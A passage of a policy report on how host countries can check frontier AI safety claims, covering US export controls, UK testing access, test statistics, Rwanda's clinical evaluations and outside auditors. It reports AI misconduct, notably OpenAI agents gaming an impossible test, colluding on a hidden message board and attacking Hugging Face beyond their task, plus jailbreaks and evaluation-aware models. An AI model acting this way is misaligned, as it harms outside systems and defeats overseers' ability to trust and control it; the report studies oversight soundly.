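The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. No such criteria currently exist, so a foreign government can't tell whether its own institute could qualify, or whether the NSA has examined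 a model its hospitals use.

The order doesn't mention foreign testers. It neither forbids a developer from sharing a model with the British institute nor helps the institute get one. It also states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Ten days later, the US government used a different power to take two models off the market.

### The June restriction on Mythos and Fable

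On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an *export control* directive, an order restricting what an American company may supply to foreigners. The directive required the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

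The reasons are not entirely clear, but two concerns may have played a part. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports for CNN that Amazon had found it. Anthropic called the jailbreaks it had seen simple, and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. UPI's *Anthropic opens Seoul office amid U.S. AI restrictions* cites a Washington Post report that officials were also alarmed that a South Korean telecoms company with suspected ties to China had access to Mythos. WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties and reportedly lost its access at the US government's request. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, but neither CNN nor UPI gives that as the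 reason.

The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that these partners were about 100 American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

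Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, even though an executive order had just disclaimed any permit system. The approval doesn't legally contradict the order, because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section. Still, for 18 days an American developer needed the government's permission to sell a finished product, and no host government could do anything about it.

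Anthropic opened its Seoul office and signed the memorandum on evaluating its models at an awkward time for Korea, when nobody there could use the two most advanced ones. British users lost access to Fable along with everyone else, even though the British institute had spent the weeks before its launch testing the model's safeguards alongside the US government and private testers. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a universal jailbreak.

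Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. In a milder case, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to this becoming normal practice.

### The dispute over British access

By September 2026 the question had shifted from who could use a model to who could test it. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until a US review was over, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

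In 2024 Anthropic worked with the British institute before releasing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the American institute had yet to produce its first evaluation. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the two institutes then tested an upgraded version together. The British institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. These cases do not fully match a senior American official's statement to Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The official may have meant that American testers had always finished first, but nobody has published dates that would show it.

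It is also unclear how much difference the request made. Anthropic had already left Mythos 5.1 out of British testing earlier that month. Washington may have asked it to do so, but Bloomberg reports that the company gave no explanation. Executive Order 14409 did not oblige either company to comply, though after the June restriction a developer might hesitate to refuse a White House request.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so developers could again share models with the British institute before release. Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). A single newspaper report is thin evidence, but it is consistent with the British AI minister's announcement that month that his testers were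 working on the latest models. Such a reversal gives Britain access but no right to it, and the White House could make the same request again.

### Who should test first

The security argument for testing at home first is serious. A model like Mythos can find software flaws very quickly, so anyone who gets it early can learn where other people's systems are weak. The White House wanted time to secure American systems before its partners had the model, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Each additional tester also adds another place where something can go wrong. In July 2026 Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during the British institute's tests, which is unlikely to have reassured officials in Washington.

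A host country can argue that it also needs time to prepare, because its hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones. If only the home government gets that time, the host starts its repairs on the day attackers can start using the model. The British government made a similar point in its reply to the American request, saying that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Australia could say the same, since an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government websites.

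Giving the host country early access to a model can also help the home government, because different testers find different things. An American official asking whether GPT-6 Astra was safe for government use would surely have wanted the British finding on unauthorised attacks as well as OpenAI's more reassuring results.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before release and American testers have exclusive access for the first 30 days. British testers then have 12 days, which is enough for some testing. If the developer finishes only 30 days before release, they have none. The British can therefore still run a useful test after the Americans, provided that the US review has a deadline and the developer leaves enough time between that deadline and release. According to press reports, the September request applied until the US review was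 over and set no date for that.

If the worry is a leak, the two governments could also test at the same time, with the British team working inside an American facility or on a system that the developer controls. This would do less to help secure American systems before anyone else sees the model, so a host that wants early access would have to accept some delay or offer something in return, such as sharing every flaw it finds with the Americans first.

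### Subjects that nobody owns

Nobody is really responsible for several of the subjects in the table, most clearly updates. The developer tests a new version for its own purposes, and the American framework deals with models before release. Nobody has to tell a host government when a filter changes. The Australian and British memoranda don't require notice, and the public accounts of the two Korean ones don't mention any such requirement. The June dispute may have led to such a change. Lutnick lifted the ban after Anthropic agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" in its models, so a deal between one government and one company may have altered how a product works for customers everywhere.

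When several parties could be responsible for an incident, it can end up that none of them takes responsibility. The developer may notice that its agent has accessed a system it shouldn't have, and the victim may notice unexplained access, but neither has all the facts. The Australian breach took place in June, and officials there disclosed it in September. In October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, though Reuters' brief account doesn't indicate that a foreign victim would be told.

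Neither the developer's tests nor the host's fully cover dangerous requests in the host's own language. A home government's testers may never try to get past a filter in Korean. Korean researchers can try it on the released model, but if the answer is harmless, they can't easily tell whether the filter worked or the model lacked the information. To find out, someone would have to ask the same questions in Korean with the safeguards off, which requires the developer's help. The ministry's plan with Anthropic to assess misuse in Korean is the closest the two Korean memoranda come to such a test, if Anthropic agrees to switch the safeguards off.

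## Why commitments are hard to verify without local evaluators

Suppose a developer tells a health ministry that it tested its latest model before release and found the risks acceptable. The ministry can rely on this only if three separate claims are true:

- someone actually ran the test
- the result is sound, meaning that the test measured the right thing on enough cases and that competent people scored it
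- the system that nurses are using today is the one the developer tested

A government can be certain of one claim about an evaluation and badly wrong about another. Apollo Research certainly tested GPT-6 Astra, but three days was too short for a sound result. The Korean institute may have measured data leaks accurately, but a ministry can't tell which product the institute calls "model B".

### Four levels of capacity

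A host country with nobody to run tests can still read the developer's reports. With a little more money, it can send its own questions to the publicly available service, and with help from its ministries, it can test a finished application. Only a few countries get early access to models with reduced safeguards.

| What the host does | Did the test take place? | Is the result sound? | Is the tested system the one in use? |
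|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's reports | Only the developer's word | Can spot weak methods and missing languages, but not false or omitted results | Can compare version names |
| Queries the public service | Yes for its own tests, no for the developer's | Can repeat tests that work with safeguards on | Can notice changes since it began watching |
| Tests the deployed application | Yes, for its own tests | Yes, for the tasks and languages it covers | Yes, until something changes |
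| Tests early with safeguards reduced | Yes, for its own tests | Can check some findings on dangerous capabilities | No, unless the developer shows that the released version is the same |

One or two technically trained officials are enough to read the test reports and find out which version the developer tested, how many cases it used, and whether the safeguards were on. Quite often they will discover that no test covered their language, which is useful to know before buying anything. But however carefully they read, they can't detect a bad result that the developer left out.

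A university group can query the public service with little more than a paid account. The group can send thousands of prompts in the local language and see whether the model refuses what the developer says it refuses. But it can't tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model lacked the knowledge to give one, and its findings may not apply to the ministry's own system.

Testing the deployed application solves that last problem and can be done without the developer's help. Testers can use the ministry's own logs to see what the assistant looked up as well as what it answered. But they learn almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station.

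To verify a developer's safety commitments, the host government needs early access to the model with its safeguards reduced. This requires specialists, secure computers, the developer's agreement and possibly the US government's permission. Even then, the results are less trustworthy if the model recognises that it is being tested.

This last kind of work is expensive. The British institute spends roughly US$80 million a year, according to an Associated Press comparison with the American centre, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Australia budgeted A$29.9 million to set up its institute. Canada started with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, for work shared by three bodies.

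Access to models depends on more than money. The American centre gets access to unreleased models with a budget of $10 million a year, not much more than Canada's original budget. Developers give it access because it belongs to their home government, an advantage a host country can't buy.

### What a clean test result proves

If testers put *n* questions to an assistant and it gets none of them dangerously wrong, its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. The chance of *n* safe answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, called the 95% upper bound. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

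If testers run 3,000 trials without a failure, the result supports the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In a service that handles 10,000 conversations a day, that bound still allows up to 10 dangerous failures a day. To lower it to one a day, the testers would need 30,000 clean trials. A single failure among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Comparing languages also takes more questions than most people expect. Say an assistant fails 2% of the time in English and 4% of the time in another language. With 200 questions in each, the testers would expect about four failures against eight, a gap that luck could easily produce. To detect the difference reliably they need about 1,140 questions per language:

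*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the languages are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the testers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Bigger differences take far fewer cases to detect. In the invented maternity clinics, about 270 cases before the update and 270 after it would be enough to detect a rise in missed danger signs from 2% to 7%.

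These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the scorers catch every failure. If testers make 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 questions 30 times each, the trials are not independent. When the assistant handles every rewording of a question alike, the testers have in effect run 100 trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. If the scorers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles.

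The weakest assumption is that the test questions are a random sample of what people will ask. Suppose officials write 3,000 carefully worded questions in the official language, and the assistant answers all of them safely. In real use, one conversation in ten mixes two languages, and the assistant fails in 5% of those. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is 50 failures, five times the maximum estimated from the test. Another 30,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would still leave out the mixed-language conversations.

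The rule of three doesn't bound the risk from attackers, because they keep trying prompts until one works, rather than choosing them at random.

### When the model changes without notice

A good test result may also no longer hold once the model changes. Developers often sell *pinned* versions, which customers select by name and expect to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that a provider may still change the software or hardware that runs the model, or alter the model itself in response to new jailbreaks. (An *API* is the connection a customer's software uses to send prompts to the model.) Outsiders rarely check for such changes. Many of them are probably improvements, but a clinic can't know whether its old test results still hold.

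Researchers have found ways to detect such changes from outside. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for each possible token, and some services show customers a few of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking* describes a method that records them repeatedly for the same prompt and uses simple statistics to distinguish a real change from the small variations between runs. The method can detect a single step of *fine-tuning* (extra training on a finished model), but many services don't show the probabilities it needs.

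*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes to a model from its output alone. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two possible next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can make it favor one of them. If a model answers "yes" to such a prompt half the time in March and nearly always in April, something has changed. In a benchmark of small changes, B3IT performed as well as methods that use token probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best output-only method.

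It is harder to check that a service is running the model its provider claims. A provider has a motive to cheat, because a compressed copy of a model costs less to run and often gives similar answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a way to catch this, but only for models whose weights anyone can download, since the auditor needs a genuine copy to compare against. No host government has its own copy of Claude or GPT-6 Astra. An intermediary that sells a ministry access could also substitute a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a low-cost test for such services.

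These methods would help a host country, but they have limits. They can show that a model changed, but not whether the change matters to patients. They compare today's model with the one the host first measured, which may not have been the one the developer tested. A filter that acts only on certain subjects can also fail to affect any of the border inputs. When Anthropic's Fable 5 quietly gave weaker help with building language models, a monitor that sent it unrelated prompts would probably have detected nothing.

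A ministry could still use change detection as an inexpensive way to decide when to repeat the full test. It would run the detector every night and bring in clinicians to repeat the test when the detector flags a change. They would also repeat it occasionally even without a flag, to catch changes the detector misses.

### Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic

Rwanda, for example, does not have a large testing institute. On 17 February 2026 its government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on education, health and the public sector. Anthropic described it as its first such agreement with an African government to cover several sectors.

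The education work began earlier, in November 2025, when the Rwandan government, Anthropic and ALX, an African technology training company, launched Chidi, a study companion built on Claude that asks students guiding questions instead of giving them answers. Anthropic (2025) planned to bring it to hundreds of thousands of learners across Africa. The agreement also includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for Rwandan educators. According to the Rwandan Ministry of Education's *ALX, Anthropic, and The Government of Rwanda Launch Landmark AI Learning Initiative*, Anthropic pays to run the model and Rwanda makes no financial commitment.

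Under the memorandum, government software developers get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training and free credits. In health, Anthropic is to support the ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. These health projects still sounded tentative when the two sides signed. Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, told The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, that AI "will be explored" for these purposes and that Anthropic would develop specific applications with government teams.

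An outsider can check very little of this. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, mentions any test or evaluation. Harris (2026) reported in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future*, for the development news site Devex, that the parties had not shared the details of the agreement two weeks after the signing. Anyone can read the exact wording of the Australian and British memoranda, but the public has only summaries of the Rwandan agreement.

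Chidi at least comes with a promise that outsiders could check. In 2025 the education minister, Joseph Nsengimana, promised to judge the pilot on "measurable improvements" and expand what worked. The early figures in the ministry's launch announcement measured use, with ALX's learners holding more than 1,100 conversations with Chidi within two days. A tutor that confidently gave wrong answers might attract just as many. A year later the partners reported first-year results (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). To meet the minister's standard, results have to cover what students learned as well as how many used the app. The three partners also have a working group that is to document lessons from the pilot for Rwanda's policy on AI in education.

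### Who answers for it

The most detailed criticism comes from Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech. In *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government* (2026), he argues that the non-binding memorandum creates a binding dependence, because switching becomes costly once developers have learned Claude Code and officials have built their work around Claude. He asks who would be accountable if Anthropic retired the model, changed its prices or handled data differently. He compares this to dependence on Huawei, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks and which governments now find very expensive to replace.

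Sofi also objects that no parliament, international body or civil society group had to review the deal. When a drug company runs a clinical trial with a health ministry, an ethics board protects the patients, who have no say in the contract. He would like similar outside review before public institutions rely on commercial AI for essential work, along with standard terms for prices and model retirement.

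The American export restrictions imposed in June 2026, three months after Sofi's article, showed that the worry about dependence was realistic. A Rwandan service built on one of Anthropic's older models would have kept working, but Rwanda had no say in which models the restrictions covered.

Some of Sofi's claims go further than the public evidence. He wrote in March that health ministry workflows "are being designed around Anthropic's model", but Kelly had described applications that the two sides had not yet developed. He also says that the agreement contains no disclosure terms covering a change in Anthropic's commercial strategy, but the parties had not shared the agreement and he doesn't explain how he knows what it contains. He still expects the partnership to bring real benefits, and he calls Rwanda's government one of the most deliberate in East Africa about technology.

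Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance told Harris that the deal was more about adoption than building local capacity, and called it "a nice way to put market capture". He conceded that training programmers on one company's tool gives them some skills, but said it also ties the government to that company. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, saw the deal as a positive step that would give Rwandan educators some of the latest models, but warned Rwanda to make sure that Anthropic doesn't misuse its data. Anthropic did not respond to Harris before publication.

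The company and the government have answered parts of this criticism elsewhere. Kelly stressed training and local ownership, and said the partners would measure success against Rwanda's development goals. The New Times reports that the agreement sets no fixed numerical targets. The ICT ministry is to coordinate deployment and ensure that every application complies with Rwandan rules, including those on data protection. In its announcement, the ministry promises "strong country ownership".

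Judging an AI system by Rwanda's goals respects the country's right to decide what matters, but those goals are a poor test of the system. Deaths from malaria depend on mosquito nets, rainfall and drugs, so they could fall for five years while an assistant's advice got steadily worse, or rise despite excellent advice.

Rwanda has institutions that could do more. UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, names the Data Protection Office and C4IR Rwanda, a technology policy centre linked to the World Economic Forum, among the main institutions in the country's AI governance. The OECD lists a Responsible AI Office within the ICT ministry. Harris notes that the national AI policy requires organisations that process personal data to verify regularly that their safety and security measures work. A data protection officer can check where patients' records go, but judging whether the medical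 advice is right has to be done by someone else.

### Testing what people will actually use

Rwandans had already done such checks on other companies' models. Eleven days before the government signed with Anthropic, a team led by Digital Umuganda, an AI company in Kigali, and PATH, an international health charity, published a test of language models for community health workers. These are local people with limited medical training who are often a village's first source of care. For the test, reported in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 101 of these workers spent three weeks recording questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Local nurses removed poor recordings and incomplete questions, leaving 5,609 questions.

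Five language models and 20 local doctors and nurses then answered the questions. Senior Rwandan doctors scored a random selection of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including possible harm and understanding of the local context. On the English questions, all five models scored higher than the clinicians, with Google's Gemini-2 averaging 4.56 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 4.53. The team also put 105 questions in Kinyarwanda. One model, Meditron, produced unusable answers, and the other four scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English but still higher than the clinicians.

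The language result matters because about three quarters of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda, according to the Associated Press article *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026), which covers a separate project funded by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs Digital Umuganda, told the AP that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care. A developer can't determine whether a tool works in Kinyarwanda by testing it in English.

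The results don't show that a clinic assistant is safe, though they are encouraging. An average of 4.5 out of 5 can include a rare answer that would kill someone. Even if none of a model's 105 Kinyarwanda answers had been dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers at nearly 3%. The nurses had also rejected more than a fifth of the original questions (1,534 of 7,143), and an assistant in a real village will receive muddled and incomplete questions. Rutunda and colleagues add that the evaluators seemed to favour the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones, and that a single question and answer is simpler than real care. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a planned field study that should be closer to daily practice.

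None of the five models was Claude, so Rwanda has a good local test and a new agreement with a developer, but the test doesn't cover that developer's model. The government could fix this fairly easily, because the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which carries out the health ministry's programmes, holds the full set of questions in a secure store. Researchers published only the 524 they selected for scoring, so thousands of others could serve as an exam that no developer has seen.

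The cost would be modest. The study paid its evaluators about $9.17 per answer. At that rate, one doctor could score 1,140 answers in each of two languages for about $21,000, and a second opinion on every answer would double that. The model's answers cost less than half a cent each. These figures exclude translation, project staff and question collection, but the total would still be tiny compared with the budget of any of the institutes that test for cyberattacks. Other countries can run such tests too. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test in Kenya, in which physicians scored answers to 507 local cases without knowing the source of each answer.

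Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having experts check every answer after launch would cost over $13 million a year in Rwanda if each of the country's about 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day. That estimate assumes reviewers would work for a tenth of what the study paid. At the study's full rate, the cost would exceed $130 million a year.

Letting AI score the answers is an obvious way to save money. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested five models as judges on the Rwandan material. Even the most expensive, Claude-4.1-Opus, cost 75 times less than a doctor. It was also the most accurate, but it matched the doctors on only 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini-2.5-Pro was too lenient, GPT-5 was too harsh, and most of the judges did worse in Kinyarwanda than in English. Almost none of them detected any demographic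 bias in about 3,000 answers, although the doctors found some. Better instructions might narrow the gap, since Williams and colleagues deliberately kept theirs simple. The doctors are also an imperfect standard, because they agreed with one another only modestly.

A ministry can avoid much of this expense by checking a random sample of answers to estimate how often the assistant fails. Having doctors score 3,000 answers a month would cost about $330,000 a year at the study's full rate. AI judges could read the rest and flag suspicious ones for a person to review. Random checks wouldn't protect patients who had already received bad answers, but they would show whether the assistant was getting worse. Finding no failures in a month's sample would support a failure rate below 0.1%.

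A small country has good reason to spend its first money here. A villager is far more likely to be harmed by a model's wrong advice about a feverish child than by a cyberattack the model made possible. Local clinicians are also better able than anyone in London or San Francisco to recognise that the advice is wrong, and the ministry can act on what it finds without waiting for the developer.

Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, so even an imperfect AI assistant could save lives there. Only a local test that also measures the care patients now receive can show whether it does.

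The argument has a limit, because a cyberattack can harm people who don't use the assistant. An attacker can break into a hospital network using a model that no Rwandan ministry ever bought, and testing the assistant on malaria questions wouldn't reveal that risk, even if all 3,000 answers were perfect.

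## Relying on other countries' institutes and outside auditors

Rwanda needs a result from another country's institute, or from an outside auditor the developer has given access, to learn whether a model could help someone break into a hospital network. Rwanda has no say in which model the institute or auditor tests or what they may publish, so Rwandan officials have to work out how much of the result applies to their country.

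### What governments have agreed to share

Australia and Britain signed an MOU on AI safety and security in May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing information about new capabilities, risks and testing practices, doing joint research on measuring and managing risks, and supporting an international network of testing bodies. Australia's institute was still being set up, so Britain will probably provide most of the expertise at first. That suits Australia well, but the overview doesn't promise Australia the test results for any particular model. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* adds only that the institutes will share "research findings", which may or may not include what UK AISI learns about a model before its release.

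Britain and Canada renewed an older partnership in October 2026. They are still only exploring coordinated evaluations, but two other parts of the agreement could help Canada more. The Cabinet Office says the two governments will set up regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and evaluation methods, and will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes countries, which are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, share intelligence. They could use these channels to share a finding that is too dangerous to publish, such as a working method of attack. South Korea, Japan and Rwanda are outside the group and would need another arrangement.

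Britain and Canada also want to develop standards that work in both countries. Aviation regulators can accept much of one another's testing because they check aircraft against similar rules. AI testers do not yet have similar rules to check against.

Even if two governments are willing to share test results, they may need the developer's permission. AISI depends on developers for access to unreleased models and may have to keep some of what it learns confidential. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a plan for developers to test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world "if desired". This would have spared each country from repeating the test, but developers could have withheld bad results. The US government can also interrupt access to models, as it did when it asked companies to hold them back from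 British testers.

### The network's joint tests

Australia and Britain promised to support the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the network that governments announced in Seoul in 2024. Its members have run tests together.

Singapore's institute led one exercise, which tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the participants' own account, names them as Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to the models, whose weights anyone can download. The prompts were in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both human reviewers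 and AI judges graded the answers.

The safeguards held better in some languages than in others, and the gap depended on the type of harm. How well the AI judges agreed with human reviewers also varied, so a country that used only AI judges could mistake a grading error for a weak safeguard, or miss a weak safeguard. The participants recommended translations that fit the local culture, tougher checks on the instructions given to AI judges, and clearer guidelines for human graders.

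A later exercise tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants ran both downloadable and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how each model scored, so a ministry can't use the exercise to choose a product.

A small institute probably gains more from taking part than from the scores. A Kenyan evaluator who has graded Kiswahili answers alongside a team from Singapore can use the same method to test any assistant a Kenyan ministry wants to buy. The scores cover only two downloadable models, so nobody can infer from them how Claude or GPT-6 Astra behaves in Kiswahili.

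### METR's six days at OpenAI

An outside auditor can sometimes get more access to a developer's systems than a foreign government can. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got unusually close access in the summer of 2026, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the access OpenAI gave outside investigators. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back to run more experiments and fill gaps in their data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts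 of agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

METR could only have reached its findings with access inside OpenAI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been trying to cheat because a mistake in the test made their tasks impossible. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that agents joined in even though they recognised that this was outside their task.

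OpenAI and METR had agreed to limit the review to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, whether the planned fixes were good enough or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. An Australian official who read the report in August would therefore not have learned that an OpenAI model had got into an Australian government website in June.

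METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to ask for data and check, as far as it could, that little was missing. OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. METR's private report contained more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning. OpenAI let METR quote 30 of them publicly, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR states at the top of the published report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. A foreign government can't see the missing passages, so it needs a statement like this from someone who has read them.

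Time was short even with the extra visits. To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read more than 70 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that METR sometimes took a while to notice, and METR could not rule out that they had lied to it.

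METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. It admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if companies won't grant it. METR, though, considered the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on, and eventually gave them much more data than it did at first. But it could have refused, which an airline cannot do after a crash.

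### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

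ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord, whose signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee both. The fourth layer is the most useful for a host country. It says the company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls "are operating as intended".

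Under that wording, an auditor could find that a filter works exactly as the company intended even if the filter is too weak. To judge whether it is strong enough, the auditor needs a standard, but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no detailed technical standards for an audit and doesn't name any auditors. The accord also includes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, likewise found no enforcement mechanism. Each company's auditor reports to that company's board, and nothing in the reported text entitles a foreign government to a copy of the auditor's report.

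*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The National Law Review's article argues that managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls. That is fair, and banks and listed companies have accepted outside auditors for decades, although many of them were required to.

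The deadlines the companies agreed to in December are firmer for the auditors than for the directors. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its independent committee meet on time.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some outside evaluation began before any of these promises. From February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR describes this pilot in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

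Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. The terms differ a good deal, as a comparison with METR's summer investigation shows.

| | METR at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
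| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Off limits | The main model; OpenAI's safeguards and fixes | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
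| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Anthropic's terms are the most generous of the three, but they apply only to METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for now. Foreign officials reading a report by one of Anthropic's outside evaluators should therefore check the evaluator's tier first, because Anthropic might approve only favourable reports from the lowest tier.

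The better terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that month that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, since the same evaluators may also work for a competitor. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. But a trade secret can also be evidence of a risk, and then somebody has to decide whether the public may see it.

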